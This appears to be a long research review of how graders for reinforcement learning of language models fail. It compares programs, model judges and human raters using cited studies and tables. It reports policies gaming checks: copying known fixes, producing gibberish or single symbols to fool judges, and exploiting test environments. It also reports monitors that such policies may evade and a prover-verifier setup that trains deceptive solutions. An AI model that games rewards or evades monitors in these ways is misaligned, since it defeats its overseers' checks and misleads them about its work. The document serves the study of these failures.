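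Evidence conflicts on whether model judges favor long answers more than people do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a 2023 study in which they did. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, found the opposite with six judges, including GPT-4.1. They compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of about 2,800 responses and with 5,000 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, then estimated which features of the responses explained the disagreements.

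The judges gave longer responses lower scores than people did, but they didn't necessarily favor short answers. On Chatbot Arena, people also gave more credit for creative and engaging writing, while judges gave more credit for bold text. The differences on technical questions were not statistically significant, although that sample was small.

Maia Polo and colleagues say their findings on length conflict with other research partly because some studies compare average scores for whole models, while theirs compares individual responses. Their data can't show what causes the differences, because nobody changed the length of a response while keeping everything else the same. The six judges differed from people in similar ways, which fits Kohli's finding that another judge adds little.

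### A monitor that reads the whole run

A second grader is more likely to catch errors the first missed if it uses evidence the first doesn't. Tests check only the finished patch. The Qwen team added a monitor that also checks how the agent produced it.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that checks each run for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original developers' fix. It examines the run's commands, network access, use of the project's history, and opened and edited files. When it finds a listed pattern, the training program reduces the reward for that behavior. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of new runs to find shortcuts that aren't on the list yet, and the team adds the ones that recur.

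The team trained versions of Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested them on three software benchmarks. The table gives the averages, and its last row is the sum of the two kinds of pass.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor, whether or not the patch passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
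| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost eight points, but passes that the team calls "clean" rose by about 20 points. A developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Some of the rise in clean passes probably reflects a real change in how the model works, since an agent that can't gain from looking up a fix has to write one.

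But the evaluation counted a pass as "clean" if the monitor detected no shortcut, and the policy had been trained to avoid whatever that same monitor detects. A pass would therefore also count as clean if it used a shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list, or a familiar one in a form the monitor misses. An independent review of the clean passes, by people or by a different system, would show how much of the improvement is real.

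The policy can also learn to evade a monitor. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that penalizing a reasoning model for suspicious thoughts could teach it to hide them. The Qwen monitor checks actions, which are harder to hide than thoughts because an agent still has to open a file to read it. Updating the list of patterns also helps, but the AI reviewer that finds new patterns misses some too.

The team also checked the tests before using them as a reward. An AI agent read each task's description and tests and flagged tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of the three benchmarks and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. This filtering targets false negatives as well as false positives, which a monitor for shortcuts can't do.

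### Judges that use the website

Judges that grade a website from its code and a few screenshots can't check whether its buttons work. When the Qwen team trained a policy against such judges, the policy wrote longer and longer code, which raised its scores.

In the team's interactive judge, a model reads the task and information about the page, then plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens. Finally, a judge checks the code and images from the recording against a rubric. With this reward, code length stayed stable and the policy scored higher on test tasks than with either static judge.

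Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, obtained a similar result with a reward model that never saw the code. They trained it on people's choices between websites and on recordings of a program using those sites. They trained one policy against this reward model and another against a reward model that saw only code. The policy with the interactive reward wrote 35.7% less code, and 11.5% of its websites failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the other policy.

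Overall quality is harder to compare. Each policy scored better on its own reward model, as expected. Another automated judge preferred the interactive policy's websites to the original model's, but only among sites that worked well enough to display.

Using an application doesn't reveal every fault. In a separate test on games, an agent that could play them recognized 71.1% of the features that human checkers had confirmed were broken, while an agent that only read the code recognized 63.0%.

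Where an interactive judge clicks partly determines what it misses. The Qwen judge plans all its actions in advance, so it can't investigate something unexpected. To save money, Chi and colleagues used mostly random clicks and typing during reinforcement learning. A policy could learn to polish only the parts of a site that a short visit reaches, although neither team reports this.

### Adding quality to an instruction checker

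Another way to combine graders is to add their rewards. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with extra conditions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program checks the condition but not whether the response answers the request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro met this condition with little more than the numbers 0 to 4. Three language-model judges gave that response an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer to the request without the condition.

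Training on the checker alone encouraged such responses. Across five small models, responses met the conditions on 45% of test prompts, up from 27%, while the quality rating from GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

The researchers first tried a judge bonus, in which a response that met at least one condition earned an extra 0.1 points if a language model rated it above that judge's average. They tested this with two policies and two judges, the untrained policy itself and a 30-billion-parameter model. The larger judge gave the highest quality ratings for both policies, 5.43 and 5.32.

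Those ratings may be too favorable to the judge bonus. The judges in training used the same grading instructions as GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation, so the policies had already been rewarded for meeting them. On most of the other measures, these policies did worse than policies trained with an alternative bonus that needs no judge.

This alternative uses the probability that the untrained model assigns to a response given the request without the conditions. A string of five numbers is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation, so it gets a low value. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

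| Training reward | Prompts with conditions met | Quality, out of 10 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus a bonus that grows with probability | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Checker plus a bonus within limits | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Simply rewarding higher probability produced even worse answers than the checker alone. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so the policy repeated itself at great length. The researchers fixed this by setting a lower and an upper limit for each prompt, based on the untrained model's own answers with and without the conditions. A response between the limits earns the bonus, and one above the upper limit earns nothing, even if it meets every condition.

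The limits preserved quality but removed about two thirds of the checker's gain in meeting conditions. Some of that gain was presumably worthless, since it came from responses that barely answered the request. The limits also rely on the untrained model already answering ordinary requests well, and they could keep a policy from improving if its better answers are unusual for that model.

### Audits and retrained judges

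The likelihood bonus uses no new information about which responses are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method without such information can be guaranteed to find a grader's false positives.

Their argument compares two situations with the same prompts, outputs and rewards. Every accepted output is correct in one, while some are wrong in the other. A program that has only these training records can't tell the situations apart, no matter how many records it gets. A method can still work in practice if it uses outside knowledge. The Qwen monitor, for example, relies on its developers' view that copying the original fix doesn't count as solving the problem.

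Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits that check whether accepted outputs are correct. Their method lowers the probability of outputs that an audit finds wrong. It also removes any part of this adjustment that would slow the overall rise in accepted outputs. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so probability taken from the wrong ones goes to the correct ones.

The experiment used a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer in which those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

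The last figure should encourage a developer who can check only some outputs. But the task had one obvious shortcut, which the model had already practiced before reinforcement learning began, and the audits were always correct. On real software, an auditor would sometimes miss the fault, and the model could then learn the errors that pass both the tests and the audit.

Occasional access to a perfect grader is less effective if the developer simply uses it in place of the faulty one. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments with planted trigger words, using a perfect grader at every tenth step made training progress slowly instead of stalling. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

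Developers can also retrain the grader on the errors they find. In the study of a yes-or-no judge whose training runs often collapsed, the researchers searched for short strings that the judge wrongly accepted and trained it to reject them. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with very many false positives account for much of the original average.

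A new search found other strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. A policy might switch to one of these, as policies did when Lyu and colleagues blocked their first trick. A developer would probably have to repeat the search and retraining as the policy changes. The study covered only one combination of policy and judge.

### Helping people check

An assistant that points out possible faults could help a hurried human rater more than a second, equally hurried rater would. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model to write critiques of code, partly by having contractors insert bugs for it to find. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

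The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which can lead a rater to reject correct code. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But if the critic and the policy come from the same model, they may have similar blind spots. A rater who trusts the critic may also stop looking for other problems.

A developer can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model to recognize correct solutions and a larger model to play two roles. In the helpful role, it wrote correct solutions that the small model would accept, and in the deceptive role, it wrote wrong ones that would fool it. Over several rounds, people with limited time checked the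 helpful solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately, so the same procedure also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The procedure also requires known answers, which are missing for most of the work that people have to judge.

The Qwen team found in 2026 that a well-designed rubric made people agree more often about the quality of websites. It also made them less likely to prefer a site that looked impressive but didn't work.

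The team also used a language model to interpret feedback from senior software engineers who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The model labeled each reply in more than 535,000 exchanges as positive, negative or neutral, and separately labeled whether any criticism was fair. After the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one.

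This feedback comes from people who have to use the policy's code, but it misses errors they don't notice. If an engineer accepts a faulty patch and moves on to the next request, the grading model can count that as approval. It can also classify a justified complaint as unfair, especially if the policy's explanation was persuasive.

Debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge, could give people a critic that searches harder for errors. Moya and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking. The feedback in that study came from an AI model, so the result doesn't show how well debate would reduce reward hacking when people give the feedback.

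## Which grader leaves the smallest blind spots

A developer who plans to combine graders still has to decide which one should do most of the work. The obvious choice is the one with the smallest blind spot, but "smallest" can mean four different things:

1. What share of wrong outputs does the grader accept before training?
2. What share does it accept after a policy has trained against it?
3. How much of the intended task does it never inspect?
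4. How likely is someone to find its mistakes later?

A grader can do well on one question and badly on another. A program that compares final answers with a key rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it does not check the reasoning. The table shows the closest available figures for each question.

| Question | Programs | Language-model judges | People with little time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 0% for a mathematics checker, 15.3% for tests of short Python exercises | 33.6% for a mathematics judge | 30% to 47% |
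| Wrong outputs accepted after training | Little change for the Python tests, at least 92% where the policy could replace the tests | About 90% in a run that collapsed | 48% to 70%, but the policies trained against imitations of people |
| Share of the task never inspected | No data | No data | No data |
| Chance of finding the mistakes later | No data | No data | No data |

Of the programs that a larger test suite rejected, the original tests had accepted 15.3%. That figure is too high, because only about half of those accepted programs were actually wrong. The 92% is an inference from the LeetCode experiment, in which 79% of outputs were wrong but passed the model's own tests and at most 7% were wrong and failed them. The figures for people come from Wen and colleagues' experiment. A column for experts with plenty of time would be empty.

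### Rules and judges on the same answers

Most of these figures come from different tasks, but Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of a rule-based checker and a language-model judge, both on the MATH-500 benchmark. The last two rows below apply the measured error rates to a hypothetical policy that writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them correct.

| | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
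| Wrong answers accepted | 0% | 33.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Correct answers rewarded | 179 of 200 | 168 of 200 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 0 of 800 | 269 of 800 |

With the judge, more than 60% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. J is positive for both graders, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that a policy would improve with either one. That prediction holds only if the grader's errors are random, and a judge's errors often aren't.

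Some models err more often by rejecting correct answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.588. The researchers made the wrong answers artificially, so these may have been easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied both kinds of grader during training. They first collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o decide which were correct. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed closely with two people.

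The rule-based checkers accepted almost no wrong answers, but one rejected 22% of the correct answers in a difficult dataset.

The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with a combined grader, in which a judge rechecked every answer the rules rejected. They started with a small general-purpose judge and then fine-tuned a copy of it on about 20,000 examples. On the answers the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, from 68% to 73%. Its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts, rose from 49% to 62%.

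The fine-tuned judge was more accurate but much easier to exploit. Its rewards rose sharply around step 450 of training, and GPT-4o's scores for the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. With the original judge, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's scores.

The same thing happened on a harder mathematics dataset and on general science questions. The mathematics scores below are averages over six benchmarks, taken at each run's best point, so they don't show how far the policy's scores fell afterwards.

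| Grader | Mathematics | Harder mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and a judge that other researchers had trained | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

On the science questions, the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, so their J was at most 0.47, lower than that of the MATH-500 judge. Yet training with the rules alone raised the science score by five points, while training with the fine-tuned judge made the policy slightly worse. A grader that rejects about half of the correct answers can therefore be more useful than one that accepts more of them but has a weakness the policy can exploit.

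The last row shows that a judge can also help. Huang and colleagues got another good result with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o, and the policy kept improving until the end of training. They recommend such judges because a policy can manipulate written reasoning.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite for open-ended requests, where judges that reasoned held up longer. The difference may come from the task, since xVerify only had to compare a short answer with a reference answer, while Liu and colleagues' judges had to assess a whole reply. The judges that Huang and colleagues compared also had different training data, so xVerify may not have been protected by its lack of written reasoning.

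### All three graders on the same conversations

Only one of these studies compares a program, a judge and people on the same cases. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to act as a customer and get a flight-booking agent to break its operator's rules. The model earned reward for the violations it provoked. Programs checked 16 of the 20 rules. The other four seemed to require an understanding of the conversation, so the researchers used a language-model judge to help check them. One of those four rules required the agent to get explicit confirmation before changing a booking.

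Two of the researchers labeled 208 cases involving those four rules. They agreed almost every time, but the judge matched their shared verdict in only 39.6% of cases and was wrong every time it reported a missing confirmation.

The model learned to trigger more false positives, which here are reported violations that never happened. During training with GRPO, the judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked the same rule found none of these violations. A model trained with direct preference optimization, which learned only from the best and worst attempts in each group, showed no such increase.

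The judge did far worse than the people and the program, but the comparison put the judge at a disadvantage because the people who labeled the cases had designed the study and had already seen how the judge could fail. Mishra and colleagues also warn that the programs that replaced the judge may miss violations that depend on meaning. The judge's errors had little effect on the study's main result. When programs checked everything, the number of rules that the best models got the agent to break fell from 12 to 11.

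### The Qwen team's three criteria

*The Verification Horizon* proposes three properties a good reward should have. Scalability means that developers can afford to produce it in the quantities training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness means that it stays reliable on unusual outputs and as the policy gets better at earning reward.

According to the Qwen team, most graders have two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness to exploitation. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges scale well and are faithful, but they are easy to exploit. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to grade at scale.

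Faithfulness corresponds to the third question in the table at the start of this section, and robustness to the second. The team bases this overview on experience and doesn't measure the three properties. The team is generous in calling judges faithful, because a judge that follows a rubric is only as faithful as the rubric. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, for example, rarely covered whether statements were true.

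### Tests and proofs

A policy can't get its code past a test with a persuasive explanation. A test's mistakes are also easier to investigate than a model judge's or a person's, because anyone can rerun the same program with more tests, as Yao and colleagues did.

The main weakness of tests is that they miss any flaw they don't check for. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. More tests of this kind wouldn't catch the poor code quality that METR's maintainers objected to.

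Tests are also unreliable if a model can exploit the environment they run in. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark in which scripts graded 13 frontier models on tool use. Each model exploited the grading in between 0% and 22.3% of its attempts. Securing the environment reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

Formal proof checking is the most exact form of test-verified reward. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true in every case it covers, including cases that a set of tests could miss. A policy can't get an invalid step accepted by making it sound convincing.

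However, the formal statement may not express what its author meant. Suppose someone writes an exercise about numbers between 1 and 2 but swaps the limits, so that *x* must be greater than 2 and less than 1. No number meets both conditions, so any conclusion follows from them, and Lean would accept a proof that *x* equals 100.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 possible faults in five collections of formal problems and confirmed 398 of them with mechanical proofs. Some statements were empty in the same way as the exercise above, which inflates scores, while others were impossible to prove, which lowers them.

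The risk is greater when a model writes the formal statement. One system translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. It still worked well as a grader when it checked the policy's most common answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with known answers.

### Judges that can read everything

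A judge can assess much more of a task than a test can. For 671 web-design tasks, the Qwen team used checklists averaging about 26 items. Only 37.7% of the items concerned whether the site worked, and the rest covered matters such as content, appearance and layout.

With these checklists, the judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of the individual comparisons between two websites. Ties may explain part of this disagreement. A judge can rank models well overall because many of its mistakes cancel out, but they don't cancel out in the individual comparisons that reinforcement learning depends on.

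The team also tested judges on whole software projects that models wrote from scratch. An agent inspected and scored each project, and the team compared its scores with the results of the original project's tests. Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it. Some repaired the project before grading it, or gave reasons to disregard failed tests.

Better instructions reduced these problems. When the agent chose the best of up to four projects, its choice matched the tests' choice 67% of the time, up from 58%. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model the team tried as a judge, matched it 70% of the time. The projects it gave a passing score averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests. The tests may have rejected some valid designs, but a gap this large suggests that the judge missed many faults.

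A judge reads everything, including text that the policy writes to influence it, such as the invented rules that fooled Liu and colleagues' judge. Giving the judge a narrower job reduces this risk, as in Arunkumar and colleagues' access-rule task, where the judge did no harm.

High accuracy before training is some evidence that a judge will improve a policy, but it is no guarantee. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. But Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original, and the policy still exploited it.

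### Experts and hurried raters

Experts with enough time can look up sources, run code and consider what the user needed, so they are probably the hardest graders to fool. This is an assumption, since none of these studies trained a policy against them. Experts also reject some acceptable work, as METR's maintainers did.

The time human grading would take is easier to estimate. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, every step required grades for 8,192 answers. If a person spent three minutes on each, a single step would take about 410 hours, and the runs lasted hundreds of steps.

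Wen and colleagues' reading task showed that three minutes isn't enough for reliable grading either. Hurried raters therefore lack the main advantage of experts, yet they still cost far more than a program.

Human grading gets harder as models improve. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people need more time to grade longer outputs and tasks with more steps. On tasks near or above expert level, people may need a model's help to find errors, and may then miss the same errors the model misses.

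When programs replace raters, human judgment remains in the answer key or tests that come with each task, as Yang and colleagues note. If the person who wrote the tests misunderstood the task, the grader will repeat the mistake every time.

### Users as graders

The Qwen team calls users the most faithful graders, because they know what they wanted, and fairly robust ones, because they judge whether the result is useful to them. Its evidence is feedback that the company's engineers gave a coding assistant in 125,528 conversations.

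In conversations that the team's language model classified as failures, 60.8% of the engineers' replies were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. The model rated 98.9% of the users' evaluations as reasonable.

The reasons for the complaints support the claim that users are faithful graders. More than half of the complaints were about faulty work, which tests might also catch. But 21.1% were about the assistant misunderstanding the request, and another 6.3% about it doing more than the user had asked. A test seldom detects either problem because it contains no information about what this particular user wanted.

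The other figures are weaker evidence. The same model labeled both the replies and the outcome of each conversation, so the two sets of labels would partly agree even if they were wrong. The 98.9% also reflects only how that model labeled the users. None of the figures shows how often a user accepted faulty work. Half of the conversations ended within three exchanges, and a bug that appeared a week later would not be in the data.

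Training on this feedback improved benchmark results, but three of the five benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench, which grades patches with tests. The improvement therefore shows that users' replies contain useful information about whether code works, but it can't show that users notice what tests miss.

A complaint is also imprecise, because much of the criticized work may have been good. When the team trained a model on the conversations and weighted all the work equally, it averaged 41.8% on the three SWE-bench versions. Giving no weight to the work that users had criticized lowered the average to 37.2%, but reducing that work's weight by a fifth raised the average to 44.4%.

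The Qwen team's claim is most plausible for users who soon find out whether the work was good, such as engineers who have to use the code, and less plausible for people who rate a chatbot's advice before following it.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

How often a grader wrongly gives credit on one task is a poor guide to how often it will do so on another. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its decisions on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics.

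Even on similar tasks, small changes in the setup can matter more than the choice of judge. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted answers with no content 66.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues tested the same model on 13 kinds of trick answers, including single symbols and gibberish, and it accepted only 1.2% on average. Their usual prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense, which may explain much of the difference.

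Precision also depends on how good the policy is. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 90% of the time, 99.4% of the accepted answers are correct. With the same grader and a policy that is right 10% of the time, only 69% are correct.

Finally, studies use different references to decide which outputs were wrong, and any fault that the reference shares with the grader goes uncounted.

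*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) avoids this problem by rewriting reference answers in ways that are certain to preserve or change their meaning, which requires no human labels or stronger model. But this method only measures mistakes that someone thought to construct, and it doesn't show how often a policy would write such answers.

### How the answer depends on the task and the policy

For mathematics problems with short answers, a rule-based checker has the smallest blind spot on the first two questions. It accepts almost no wrong answers, and the policy didn't learn to exploit it in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But the checker has a large blind spot if the developer also cares about the reasoning.

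When correct answers can take many forms, as in general science, rule-based graders reject too many of them. Adding a model judge then makes sense if the developer tests it against trick answers first and watches for a sudden rise in reward during training.

For software, tests are the best starting point as long as the agent can't change them or look up the solution. Tests don't cover code quality or any requirement nobody wrote a test for, so a model judge or a person still has to check those. For open-ended advice, usually no program can grade the answer. A model judge is affordable but easy to influence, and expert review is too expensive for most of the training data.

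All these answers can change as the policy improves. Rule-based checkers accepted a smaller share of correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because the stronger models solved problems with more complicated answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The reward is therefore least reliable on the problems a strong policy can still learn from.

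A judge that is safe with one policy may be unsafe with a better one. Huang and colleagues' original judge accepted single-symbol answers 23.6% of the time, but the policy never exploited this. The researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to find the trick, but they didn't test a stronger one. A developer who upgrades the policy would therefore have to test the judge again.
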